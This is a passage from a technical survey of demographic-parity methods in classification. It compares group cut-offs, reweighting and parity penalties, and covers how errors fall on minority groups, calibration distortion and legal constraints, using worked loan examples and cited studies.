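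*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) extends the theory to several sensitive features, such as sex and race, and allows small gaps between groups. A designer can require parity among all combinations of the features, which for two sexes and two races means four groups with four cut-offs. Or the designer can require parity between the sexes and between the races separately. A person's cut-off is then one half plus an adjustment for sex and an adjustment for race. Parity among all combinations is stricter, because a model can select men and women at equal rates, and both races at equal rates, while selecting very few women of one race.

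The paper turns the theory into two algorithms. One adjusts the cut-offs of a finished model, and the other trains a model with a separate weight for each example. On the Adult and COMPAS data, both usually achieved a better trade-off than Agarwal and colleagues' method and another method that adjusts finished models. In theory the two algorithms should make identical decisions, but the one that changes training often did better, especially on COMPAS, the smaller data set. So when data is limited, weighting examples during training can work better than adjusting cut-offs.

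### When the model cannot use the group

A group-blind model cannot apply one cut-off to A and another to B. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, worked out the best such a model can do. Its cut-off varies from person to person, depending on how strongly their features suggest that they belong to one group or the other. For the parity gap between A and B, the rule is

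$$\eta(x) \ge \tfrac12 - \frac{\mu}{2}\cdot\frac{q(x)-p_A}{p_A\,p_B}$$

Here η(x) is the share of people with features x who repay, whatever their group, and q(x) is the share of them who belong to A. With μ at 0.08, the cut-offs in the loan example are as follows:

| Share of A among people with the same features | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.525 |
| 20% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.425 |
| 80% | 0.35 |
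| 100% | 0.30 |

If the features identify the group perfectly, the rule reduces to the two group cut-offs of 0.30 and 0.55. If they carry no information about the group, everyone has the same cut-off of 0.50. In between, the same μ moves the cut-offs less than it would in a group-aware model, so reaching parity requires a larger μ.

The rule can also reject one applicant and approve another from the same group who is less likely to repay. Suppose that group membership makes no difference to repayment once the features are known, and consider two applicants in A. The first repays with probability 0.52, and 10% of the people who share their features belong to A. The second repays with probability 0.43, and 50% of the people who share their features belong to A. The model rejects the first applicant, whose cut-off is 0.525, and approves the second, whose cut-off is 0.425. Separate group cut-offs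 never do this, because everybody in a group faces the same one.

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove similar results for models that predict a number, such as a salary. With two groups, the best group-blind prediction under parity depends only on the outcome that a person's features predict and how strongly those features point to one group. This prediction generally does not preserve the order within groups. For classification, they also show that a lender that approves fewer people overall may have to approve someone whom a more lenient lender would reject.

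To apply the rule, Menon and Williamson train one logistic regression to predict the outcome and another to predict the group, then combine the two scores. The designer can change the strength of the adjustment without retraining either model. On the German credit data, with customers grouped by whether they were over 25, this method was generally competitive with a constrained method by Zafar and colleagues, and it had lower error when the parity requirement was strict.

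### What group-blind training costs

In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) make the strongest case against group-blind parity methods, which use group membership during training but withhold it from the finished model. These methods include parity penalties and explicit weights when the model is group-blind.

If a group-blind rule and separate cut-offs for the two groups select the same share of A and the same share of B, the group-blind rule cannot be more accurate. The cut-offs select the people in each group who are most likely to have a positive outcome. A rule that selects anybody else must pass over a more likely person for a less likely one, so the two are equally accurate only if they make the same decisions. The proof assumes that the designer knows the true probabilities. The result still holds if the lender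 can make only a fixed number of loans, or if the designer rules out taking approvals away from members of the disadvantaged group.

A group-blind method can raise a group's selection rate by rewarding a trait that is merely more common in that group. Lipton and colleagues showed this by simulating 2,000 job candidates, half of them women. Past hiring depended only on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had never affected hiring. An ordinary model was 96% accurate but hired women at only 26% of the rate for men. Zafar and colleagues' group-blind method raised this ratio to 105% by giving credit for long hair, and accuracy fell to 74%. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom the ordinary model would have hired, and it hired some long-haired men whom the ordinary model would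 have rejected for lack of experience.

Most of the lost accuracy in this example would occur under any method that closes the hiring gap. The simulation's settings imply that the ordinary model hired roughly half of the men and a seventh of the women. When groups are equal in size and predictions are nearly perfect, each percentage point by which the gap narrows lowers accuracy by about half a percentage point. The example is therefore better evidence about who gets hired than about how much accuracy is lost by ignoring group membership. With separate cut-offs for each group, the employer would have hired the most experienced women and the most experienced men.

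The same thing happened with real applicants. Lipton and colleagues used records of about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's programme at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a disparity by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The other features revealed little about gender. A model that predicted gender from them would rank a random woman above a random man 59% of the time, against 50% by chance. Group-blind training moved 43 test applicants from admission to rejection, and 5 of them were women, whose features resembled those of male applicants.

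In the ordinary model, women's admission rate was 71.4% of men's. Group-blind training could raise this ratio to at most 77.6%. Separate cut-offs for each group raised it only slightly more, to 78.3%, at the same accuracy, but they could raise it to about 100% if the designer accepted losing less than one further percentage point of accuracy.

Lipton and colleagues then repeated the comparison on five public data sets. The table gives accuracy and the ratio of the groups' selection rates, where 100% means parity. The cut-offs in the last column are as accurate as the group-blind training.

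| Prediction | Ordinary model | Group-blind parity training | Group cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 85%, ratio 31% | 85%, ratio 29% | Ratio 53% |
| Response to bank marketing | 89%, ratio 82% | 89%, ratio 102% | Ratio 100% |
| Credit card default | 82%, ratio 88% | 74%, ratio 85% | Ratio 100% |
| Employee departures | 87%, ratio 65% | 86%, ratio 69% | Ratio 100% |
| Customer departures | 80%, ratio 49% | 79%, ratio 84% | Ratio 100% |

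The cut-offs came much closer to parity on four of the five data sets, and both methods reached it on the marketing data. But the table probably overstates the disadvantage of group-blind methods. Zafar and colleagues' method limits the covariance between group and score, which only loosely tracks the gap in decisions, and it made the ratio slightly worse on the income and credit card data. A better group-blind method might have narrowed the difference, though the theorem shows that it could not have reversed it, at least when the probabilities are known.

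### Networks that infer the group

A large neural network may learn to infer group membership without being given it. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on celebrity photographs to predict one attribute, such as whether a person was smiling. They penalized the squared difference in average scores between groups defined by a second, protected attribute, such as sex. They trained networks at 12 penalty strengths for each of 72 pairs of attributes, then tested how well a linear model could predict the protected attribute from each network's last internal layer.

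In 71 of the 72 pairs, a stronger penalty tended to make the protected attribute easier to read, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. When the network predicted the label "attractive" with parity between men and women, the accuracy of reading a person's sex rose by up to 8 points, to 98%. The penalty does not require the network to detect sex, but a network that can tell the groups apart can treat them differently, which closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy.

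To test whether the penalised networks treated the groups differently, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that does so explicitly. It has one output for the task and another for the protected attribute, and its decision depends on a weighted sum of the two, which is equivalent to shifting the task threshold according to the inferred group. With suitable weights, this network reproduced a penalised network's decisions about as well as a second penalised network trained from a different random start.

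Switching each person's inferred sex changed up to 30% of decisions on the "attractive" label under the strongest penalties, while retraining from a different random start changed only about 7%. When the training data was relabelled instead of using a penalty, the switch changed up to 35% of decisions. In the smiling task, where the penalty narrowed the gap only from 15 to 10 points, the effect was too small to distinguish from random variation. The findings therefore apply to some tasks and methods, but not to every model trained for parity.

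The study also compared the methods' accuracy and reliability. On eight tasks, each method had to remove at least 80% of the original gap:

| Method | Tasks on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Group cut-offs | 8 of 8 |
| Network with an open group output | 8 of 8 |
| Relabelling | 4 of 8 |
| Squared parity penalty | 1 of 8 |

When several methods reached the target, their accuracies were usually within about a percentage point of each other. On these data, separate cut-offs thus mainly offered better control over parity, rather than more parity for the same number of errors. The comparison favours the group-blind methods because photographs reveal a person's sex almost perfectly, so a network can come close to using separate cut-offs without being told the group.

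### Legal and practical limits

The main objection to separate cut-offs is that they may be unlawful. Lohaus and colleagues cite a 1991 amendment to Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act that bars employers from setting different cut-offs on job tests by race, color, sex, religion or national origin, even as affirmative action. On their 2022 reading of US law, treating people differently by group can be unlawful in education and housing too, even as a remedy for unequal outcomes. They say European Union law leaves more room for such remedies. Lipton and colleagues are less definite about US law and say the legality of using group membership in this technical sense is debated.

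Where separate cut-offs are banned, the alternatives may also be open to legal challenge. A group-aware model trained with Kamiran and Calders's weights approves people above 0.335 in A and 0.54 in B, so it makes the same decisions as a model with those cut-offs written into it. Group-blind models do not use the recorded group, but Lohaus and colleagues argue that US courts look at how a system behaves. They conclude that a penalised network that systematically treats people differently by inferred sex is open to the same legal challenge as explicit cut-offs, and they call for legal reform to explicitly allow such methods. Lipton and colleagues add that rewarding group-blind parity gives designers a reason to collect features that predict the group but not the outcome.

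Sometimes the designer can't use separate thresholds because nobody records the group when the decision is made. A lender might know the ethnicity of past borrowers from a survey but not that of a new applicant. It must then use a group-blind model and accept extra errors, the number of which depends on how well the features predict the group. Lohaus and colleagues' group-blind network, using photographs from which sex could be identified 98% of the time, was nearly as accurate as cut-offs based on people's true group. When the features barely predict gender, as in the admissions data, more of a group-blind model's adjustments go to the wrong people.

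## Which group bears the cost

In the loan example, a parity penalty adjusts each member of group A four times as strongly as each member of group B, because A has a quarter as many people. If "efficient" means accurate for the minority, this larger adjustment mostly does harm, even though it looks like extra help. It moves the minority's selection rate towards the majority's without making the model better at judging members of the minority. Kamiran and Calders's weights have a similar problem.

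### Why the majority sets the common rate

Suppose the lender can tell exactly who will repay. If it must approve a share q of a group whose base rate is π, it makes at least |q − π| mistakes per member. When q is above π, it runs out of repayers and has to approve defaulters. When q is below π, it has to reject repayers. Parity requires the same q in both groups, so the lowest possible error rate is the minimum of

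$$0.2\,\lvert q-0.3\rvert + 0.8\,\lvert q-0.5\rvert$$

Between 30% and 50%, each point added to q creates 2 mistakes in A and removes 8 in B. Total mistakes are therefore lowest at q = 50%, which is B's base rate. No decision in B changes, and all 40 mistakes are in A.

If one group has more than half of the people, the common rate equals that group's base rate, however much the base rates differ. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, give the formula for any number of groups and outcomes. For yes-or-no decisions, the best common rate is the median of the base rates, weighted by group size. If groups with 40%, 35% and 25% of the people have base rates of 30%, 40% and 50%, the common rate is 40%, and the middle group bears no errors although it is not the largest.

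The all-or-nothing result arises when error is measured by the number of mistakes. Xian and colleagues also give the formula for squared error, where parity means that both groups have the same distribution of scores. In the loan example, the average score is then 46% in both groups. B bears some of the error, but the average error per member is still 16 times as large in A as in B.

The 40 mistakes in A are loans to people who will default, so they may not be bad for the people concerned. In *Fairness May Backfire*, Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) prove that when the most accurate group-aware model is chosen under a parity limit, the limit never lowers the selection rate of the less-selected group and never raises its precision, the share of approved people who repay. In A, the selection rate rises from 30% to 50%, and precision drops from 100% to 60%. Yang and colleagues warn that defaults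 can damage borrowers' credit scores and make the whole group look riskier. If A's base rate were 70% instead, parity would lower its selection rate to 50%, and the 40 mistakes would be rejections of people who would have repaid.

### A theorem that allows a small gap

Lei, Gohari and Farnia (2024), in *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms*, prove a version of this result that does not require exact parity. They assume that the features and the group together determine the outcome, that the model can use the group and make random decisions, and that it minimises mistakes. One group must have a share of ½ + δ, with δ above zero. For yes-or-no decisions, every group g then satisfies

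$$\lvert r_g - \pi_{\text{maj}}\rvert \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{4\delta}\right)$$

where π_maj is the majority's base rate and ε is the limit on disparity. With two groups, their disparity measure is twice the parity gap.

In the loan example, δ is 0.3 and the factor in brackets is 1.33. If the lender allows a gap of 5 points, ε is 10 points, and neither group's selection rate can be more than about 13 points from 50%. This bound is loose, because the best model would leave B at 50% and raise A to 45%. At exact parity the bound is zero, so both groups must have a rate of 50%. With a majority of only 51%, the factor is 25.5, and the theorem is uninformative unless the gap is tiny.

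The result is weaker when the designer limits a different measure of dependence between group and decision, such as mutual information or maximal correlation. Lei and colleagues can then bound only the average distance from the majority's base rate, weighted by group size, so a small minority can be far from that rate while the average stays low. The bounds can also be very loose. For the loan applicants, limiting mutual information to 0.01 gives a bound of 19 points, but the original 20-point gap has a mutual information of only about 0.013.

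Real features don't determine who will repay, so Lei and colleagues change the loss to the average distance between the model's probability of approving a person and that person's true probability of repaying. The calculation from the simple case still applies. Raising A's average approval probability from 0.3 to 0.5 gives its members an average loss of at least 0.2, however the model spreads the increase among them.

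Their own proof needs an extra assumption. It holds, for example, if the features other than group membership are independent of the group, both overall and among people with the same outcome. That condition is very restrictive when base rates differ. In group A, 30% of applicants repay and 70% default, while in group B half repay and half default. The two groups can have the same distribution of features only if repayers and defaulters do too, in which case the features carry no information about repayment. A further theorem allows small departures from the assumption, but the researchers could not check it on their data.

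If the lender cannot be sure who will repay and wants to minimise mistakes, the majority also bears some of the added mistakes. Suppose the lender approves 30% of A and 50% of B before any correction, and that 8% of each group falls into every 10-point band of true repayment probability near the cut-off. For μ = 0.08, the best cut-offs are 0.30 for A and 0.55 for B. These raise A's selection rate by 16 points and lower B's by 4, bringing both to 46%. For every 1,000 applicants, the expected number of mistakes rises by 6.4 in A and 1.6 in B. Group A, the minority, makes up a fifth of the applicants but bears four fifths of the added mistakes, which is 16 times as many per person as in B.

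### Tests on defendants, incomes and photographs

Lei and colleagues tested whether penalised models converge on the majority's rate. They sampled the COMPAS data so that 80% of the defendants were non-white, and the Adult data so that 80% of the people were men. They trained neural networks with a penalty on a smoothed estimate of the gap in decisions. The last row for each data set shows their remedy, which adds robust group weights to the penalty.

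| Data set and training | Selection rate, majority | Selection rate, minority | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, no penalty | 54.0% | 25.3% | 68.0% |
| COMPAS, parity penalty | 53.7% | 51.0% | 66.8% |
| COMPAS, penalty and robust weights | 38.4% | 37.5% | 66.0% |
| Adult, no penalty | 26.0% | 7.7% | 85.1% |
| Adult, parity penalty | 25.0% | 22.7% | 83.2% |
| Adult, penalty and robust weights | 16.6% | 15.4% | 82.5% |

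The penalty moved the minority almost all the way to the majority's rate on both data sets. This is closer to the theorem than to the calculation with uncertain outcomes, in which the majority moved a quarter as far as the minority. On Adult, the network predicted a high income for three times as many women. On COMPAS, the penalty doubled the share of white defendants whom the network predicted would reoffend. Logistic regression with a penalty on maximal correlation produced the same pattern, although the theorem for that measure is weaker.

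A test on celebrity photographs gave a more extreme result. The networks predicted whether a person was male or female, and the sample was divided into blond people (80%) and everyone else. The ordinary network labelled 57.3% of the non-blond minority as female. With a penalty on mutual information, that figure rose to 98.8%, while overall accuracy barely changed.

### When organisations train a model together

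Selection rates show where the groups converge but don't measure how much accuracy the minority loses. Lei and colleagues measured accuracy more directly in a simulation of federated learning, in which several organisations, or "clients", train a shared model without pooling their data. They divided part of the Adult data among four clients with 3,000 training examples each. Women made up 80% of one client's data and 20% of each of the others', which made them a 35% minority overall.

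| Training | Accuracy, mostly female client | Accuracy, mostly male clients |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no penalty | 82.5% | 90.3% |
| Shared model, parity penalty | 74.8% | 89.9% |
| Shared model, penalty and robust weights | 79.3% | 89.6% |
| Separate models, parity penalty | 79.0% | 88.2% |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 7.7 points for the mostly female client and by 0.4 points for the others. The mostly female client would have done 4.2 points better by training alone under the same penalty, even with a quarter of the data, so it had little reason to take part in joint training. A second parity penalty gave nearly identical results.

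### Why a stronger pull does not mean a better fit

The effective weights are consistent with these results. The penalty favours every approval in A, whether or not the applicant would repay, so a larger adjustment only raises A's selection rate further. To fit A better, the model would need more weight on both repayers and defaulters in A, because it learns who repays by comparing them, but the penalty lowers A's total weight.

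The adjustment is larger in A because closing the gap there takes fewer changed decisions. If the lender can predict repayment perfectly, changing decisions in A closes the gap long before μ is high enough to change any decision in B.

### Adding a group weight to the penalty

In their experiments, Lei and colleagues use group weights as the remedy. Their algorithm alternates between updating the model to reduce the penalised loss and shifting weight towards the group with the higher loss. A limit keeps the weights within a set distance of the groups' actual shares. The model therefore has to perform reasonably well even if the minority made up more of the population.

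Combined with a penalty, a group weight changes the rate on which the groups converge, though it does not produce parity on its own. If A and B have equal weight in the loan example, every common rate between 30% and 50% has the same weighted error. With slightly more weight on A, the best common rate is 30%, and all the errors are in B.

In the experiments, the groups' selection rates converged to about 38% on COMPAS and 16% on Adult, close to the midpoints of their original rates (40% and 17%). Overall accuracy fell by less than one further percentage point. In the federated test, the mostly female client recovered to about the accuracy it could achieve alone, while its parity gap rose from 2 to 4 percentage points.

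The remedy can add many more mistakes when predictions are very accurate. If a lender with perfect predictions chose a common rate of 40%, it would make 20 mistakes in A and 80 in B. Each group's error rate would be 10%, but the total would rise from 40 mistakes to 100.

### Kamiran and Calders's weights also move small groups further

Kamiran and Calders's weights pull each group towards the overall rate instead of the majority's rate. These two rates are close when one group dominates the data. For the loan applicants, the overall rate of 46% is 16 points from A's base rate and 4 points from B's.

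Ionescu and colleagues measured how this affects missed cases. They simulated 10,000 people for each of six combinations of group size and base rate, and repeated the simulation 3,000 times. They trained six kinds of classifier on 70% of the people, with and without the weights, and tested them on the rest. The classifiers were two versions of logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network.

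Under logistic regression, the weights raised a minority group's false negative rate from 30.7% to 36.8% when its base rate was 13.5% and the majority's was 10%. That is about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the minority. The table shows how the harm to the group with the higher base rate depended on that group's size.

| Higher-rate group's share of the data | Base rates, higher and lower | Rise in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
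|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5% and 10% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5% and 10% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% | 10% and 7% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% | 10% and 7% | 2.0 points | 20 |

Each group's distance from the overall rate explains this pattern, because it sets the shift in the group's log-odds. The higher-rate group's shift was −0.26 when it was a minority, −0.16 to −0.18 when the groups were equal in size, and −0.07 when it was the majority. The two rows for equal-sized groups differ because the number of missed cases also depends on how many people with the condition have scores just above the cut-off.

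The weights made the groups' false negative rates more equal, but the same formula can raise or lower a minority's false negative rate, depending on which group has the higher base rate. In the simulations where the minority had the higher base rate, 74% of the narrowing came from a rise in the minority's false negative rate. Where the majority had the higher base rate, 15% came from a rise in the majority's false negative rate, and the minority's fell by 11.2 points.

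Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier and condition. When the minority had the higher base rate, the figures imply about 16 more missed cases in the minority and 17 fewer in the majority for every 10,000 people in the data. Accuracy within the minority also barely changed. For every 10,000 minority members, the model made about 154 fewer positive predictions, of which 82 had been correct and 72 had been false alarms, so the group's total errors rose by only about 10.

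For designers who want to rule out harm, *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) proposes that no group's risk should be higher than under the ordinary model. If "risk" means the error rate, a tolerance of 0.2 points would let this case pass. A designer who cares about missed patients has to apply the test to false negative rates.

The direction of the effect was nearly the same for all six classifiers. When the minority had the higher base rate, its false negative rate rose by between 3.9 points (gradient boosting) and 6.2 points (one of the logistic regressions), compared with 1.4 to 2.3 points for a majority with the higher base rate. The decision tree had missed cases about equally often in both groups when the minority had the higher base rate, but weighting made it miss them 4.3 points more often in the minority.

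A designer could reduce the minority's share of the burden by balancing the groups before applying the formula. In the simulation with a higher-rate minority, this would move the overall rate from 10.7% to about 11.8% and shrink the minority's shift from −0.26 to −0.16. The simulation with equal groups had the same minority shift, and the false negative rate there rose by 3.6 points instead of 6.1. The majority, however, would move further. Ionescu and colleagues did not test this combination.

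The study did not compare the weights with penalties, so its results cannot show which method is worse for a minority. Theory suggests that the two methods differ little at the same parity gap. With base rates of 13.5% in the minority and 10% in the majority, the weights imply cut-offs of about 0.57 and 0.48 respectively. A penalty with μ at about 0.026 would produce almost the same cut-offs.

The simulations also assume that the recorded outcomes are accurate and that the features are independent of the group. If doctors had failed to record many of the minority's cases, its true base rate would be higher than the recorded one, and the weights that create error in the simulations could instead correct for the missing cases.

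### The same reversal in hospital records

Researchers at the same medical centre had already seen this effect in real patients. In *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024) used records of 19,430 women who gave birth at a Los Angeles hospital. They trained three kinds of model to predict whether a woman would screen positive for postpartum depression. Non-Hispanic White women were 56% of the patients and were less likely to screen positive than women from racial and ethnic minorities.

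| Minority patients' rate minus White patients' rate | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | +23.8 points | +2.2 points |
| False negatives | −18.4 points | +1.8 points |

Without weights, the models missed cases less often among minority patients than among White patients, but with Kamiran and Calders's weights they missed them slightly more often. Wong and colleagues point out that minority women are already underdiagnosed, so the weights may add to this disadvantage, even though the result is a clear improvement by the usual fairness measures because both differences are close to zero. It is not possible to tell from the averages how much of the change came from more missed cases among minority patients and how much from fewer among White patients.

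The weights almost eliminated the parity gap in the hospital data but closed only about half of it in the simulations. One likely reason is that the hospital models predicted poorly. They ranked a random positive case above a random negative one only 60% to 64% of the time, compared with about 96% for logistic regression in the simulations. When the other features predict little, a modest shift for a whole group can change many decisions.

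### Group-blind models can lower both groups' rates

When a model can use group membership, parity moves the two groups' selection rates in predictable directions. Yang and colleagues prove that these directions are no longer guaranteed when the model cannot use group membership. The higher cut-off for people who resemble the more-selected group then also applies to some members of the other group.

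Suppose 300 loan applicants share the same features, 51% of them repay, and 30 of them belong to group A. Without a parity penalty, a group-blind model approves all 300. A penalty with μ at 0.08 raises their cut-off to 0.525, so the model rejects them all. A's selection rate falls by 15 points and B's by about 34. If no other decision changes, the gap narrows by 19 points and both groups receive fewer loans.

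*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this kind of outcome "levelling down" and argues that many current fairness measures suffer from it. Yang and colleagues show that it can happen even with the best possible group-blind model, so better training does not necessarily prevent it. Both groups' selection rates fall when all the changed decisions concern people who resemble the more-selected group, and rise when they all concern people who resemble the less-selected group. In mixed cases, a loose parity limit can lower a group's selection rate, and tightening the limit can then raise it above its original level.

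## What parity costs in accuracy and calibration

When base rates differ, selecting groups at equal rates causes some minimum number of errors, whether the designer uses a penalty, explicit weights or separate cut-offs. The choice of method affects only the errors above that minimum and how they are divided between the groups. In this section, "efficient" mainly means parity gained per added error. When base rates differ, giving the groups equal average scores also makes the scores miscalibrated for at least one group. Calibration helps the designer control decisions based on the scores, because a lender can't set an interest rate from a score of 0.3 without knowing what probability it represents.

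### The minimum error under parity

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the minimum with a short argument. A group's selection rate equals its base rate, plus the share of its members whom the model wrongly approves, minus the share whom it wrongly rejects. The group's error rate e is the sum of those two shares, so the selection rate can't be further from the base rate than the error rate:

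$$\lvert r_g-\pi_g\rvert \le e_g$$

Under exact parity, both groups have the same selection rate r. The distance between the two base rates is at most the distance from one to r plus the distance from r to the other:

$$\lvert\pi_A-\pi_B\rvert \;\le\; \lvert\pi_A-r\rvert+\lvert r-\pi_B\rvert \;\le\; e_A+e_B$$

For the loan applicants, the two groups' error rates must therefore add up to at least 20%, so at least one group must have an error rate of 10% or more. This holds for every algorithm and every set of features.

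The sum of the two error rates counts both groups equally, whatever their sizes, but overall error weights them by size. It is 0.2 times A's error rate plus 0.8 times B's. If only A has errors, at a rate of 0.2, the overall error rate is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If only B has errors, at the same rate, it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Training that minimises overall error therefore tends to put the errors on A, the minority, by moving its selection rate to the majority's.

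If the designer accepts some gap, the minimum falls by the size of that gap:

$$e_A+e_B \;\ge\; \lvert\pi_A-\pi_B\rvert-\lvert r_A-r_B\rvert$$

With a gap of 5 points, the lender's two error rates must add up to at least 0.15.

This is a limit on total error, not on the error that parity adds. A wrong approval and a wrong rejection in the same group cancel out in the selection rate, so ordinary models often have far more error than the minimum. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult census data, for example, the base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so under parity the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.197. Their ordinary neural network already had a total of 0.275.

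They then used adversarial training at several strengths, with a second network predicting a person's sex from the first network's last hidden layer. The error rates below for men and women follow from the sums and differences they report.

| Strength of the adversary | Parity gap | Overall error | Men's error | Women's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 15.7% | 19.5% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 16.2% | 19.6% | 9.0% |
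| 5 | 3.2 points | 16.6% | 20.1% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 20.1% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Closing most of the gap raised overall error by only 0.9 points, but closing the last 0.4 points raised it by another 3.5. At a penalty strength of 5, error rose by about 1.5 points for women, who were a third of the data, and by about half a point for men.

The first steps toward parity reduce accuracy only slightly because they change decisions about people whose true probability is near one half. Going further means changing decisions in clearer cases, which reduces accuracy more.

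### The perfect model that parity forbids

Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor when groups have different base rates, even though a prediction that matches the actual outcome can hardly be discriminatory. They prefer equalized odds and equal true positive rates, which a perfect predictor always satisfies and which become easier to satisfy as predictions improve.

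Requiring parity tends to add more errors as predictions improve. A lender that gives everyone the same answer already has parity, so the requirement adds none. For a lender with perfect predictions, the requirement raises errors from zero to at least 40 per 1,000 applicants. In the extreme case, where everyone in one group repays and everyone in the other defaults, the two groups' error rates under parity add up to at least 1. The lender can reach that minimum by giving everyone the same answer, so its information about applicants can't help it reduce errors.

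The bound quantifies the objection, but that number matters only if the lender should be predicting the recorded outcomes. The bound also applies equally to penalties and weights, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

### Why calibrated scores can't have equal averages

If a score is calibrated within group A, 10% of the people in A with a score of 0.1 repay, 20% of those with a score of 0.2 repay, and so on. The average score in A therefore equals A's base rate, the share of people who repay. The same holds for B, so calibrated scores average 0.3 in A and 0.5 in B. If a designer makes the two averages equal, the scores in at least one group are no longer calibrated.

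The size of the problem follows from rearranging four averages:

$$(\pi_B-\bar s_B)-(\pi_A-\bar s_A) \;=\; (\pi_B-\pi_A)-(\bar s_B-\bar s_A)$$

The left side is the calibration gap, the difference between the groups in how far their scores understate the outcome. This gap and the gap in mean scores always add up to the difference in base rates. If the scores start out calibrated, each point a penalty takes off the gap in mean scores therefore adds a point to the calibration gap. If both groups' mean scores end up at 0.46, A's scores are 16 points too high on average and B's are 4 points too low.

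Calibration therefore starts to worsen with the first step toward parity, when accuracy may hardly change. Overall accuracy barely changed in the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, but with Kamiran and Calders's weights, a patient from a minority group with the higher base rate and a true risk of 50% would get a score of about 44%.

Equal selection rates do not conflict with calibration in this way, because separate cut-offs for each group can equalize the rates without changing the scores. A penalty on the gap in average scores damages calibration because it pushes those averages together, which parity in decisions does not require.

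Separate cut-offs still change how likely an approved applicant is to repay. In the example with perfect predictions, only 60% of the approved applicants in A repay. An investor who buys the loans and sees only the lender's decisions would therefore have good reason to value loans to A less.

### How far weights and penalties move the scores

The distortion is easiest to compare in a group-aware model flexible enough to learn everyone's true probability η. In such a model, Kamiran and Calders's weights produce a score of 0.46 both for people in group A with a true probability of 0.30 and for people in group B with a true probability of 0.50.

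Under a penalty on average scores, training settles where the ordinary loss and the penalty push a score equally hard in opposite directions. In A, this happens when

$$s = \eta + k\,s(1-s)$$

In B the sign is reversed and k is a quarter as large. With k held at 0.4 in A, solving the equation with η = 0.30 gives a score of about 0.40. With k at 0.1 in B, a true probability of 0.50 gets a score of about 0.475.

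| True probability | A, penalty | A, weights | B, penalty | B, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

At this setting, the penalty distorts scores less than the weights only because it is weaker. If k in A rises to about 0.64, the penalty turns a score of 0.30 into 0.46, as the weights do, and its other scores in A are within about 2.5 points of those from the weights. The distortion depends mostly on how far the method moves the group.

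Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, show how this kind of distortion affects log loss. They treat a model trained under a parity constraint as if it had been trained without one on a "tilted" version of the data, where the groups differ less. Its loss on the real data then has three parts. The first comes from outcomes that nobody could predict, the second from the model's imperfect fit to the tilted data, and the third from the tilt itself. This third part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the tilted ones.

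Suppose the lender knows only each applicant's group, so the true probabilities are 0.30 in A and 0.50 in B. Giving every applicant a score of 0.46 adds 0.053 to the average log loss in A and 0.003 in B, or 0.013 overall. The average increase is about 17 times as large in A as in B. Scores of 0.40 in A and 0.475 in B, which close 12 of the 20 points between the groups, add only 0.005 overall. The added loss is roughly proportional to the square of the reduction in the gap.

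Cen and colleagues' tilted data is a theoretical device, but it supports describing parity constraints as hidden reweighting, because weights also change the training distribution. Their main result is a formula for an upper limit on the loss of the best models at each parity gap. The formula assumes that features are independent of group and that group membership shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, but it still worked in their tests on synthetic data when the exact conditions did not hold.

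They propose using it in US employment discrimination cases, where the plaintiff may have to show that a less discriminatory model with comparable performance existed. The plaintiff could train as few as seven small models with parity penalties of different strengths, fit the curve to their results, and extrapolate to a model the size of the employer's.

### Undoing the distortion

In the flexible group-aware model, a designer who knows the strength of the adjustment can reverse it exactly. With Kamiran and Calders's weights, subtracting 0.69 from the log-odds in A turns a score of 0.46 back into 0.30. With the penalty, replacing each score s with s − k·s(1 − s) turns 0.396 back into 0.30. The designer can calculate k from the group's share of the data, the gap that remains at the end of training, and λ.

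*Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) covers the correction for weights as a case of "label shift", in which the share of positive outcomes changes but people with a given outcome have the same mix of features as before. The paper shows that the best recalibration then combines ordinary recalibration with a correction for the changed share. Kamiran and Calders's weights produce label shift within each group, because they change the weighted share of repayers but not the mix of features among repayers or among defaulters.

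Reversing the distortion also brings back the 20-point gap in average scores. The lender can keep the decisions it made with the distorted scores and use the corrected scores to set interest rates. This is equivalent to training an ordinary model and applying cut-offs of 0.335 in A and 0.54 in B. For the penalty with k at 0.4, the equivalent cut-offs are 0.40 in A and 0.525 in B.

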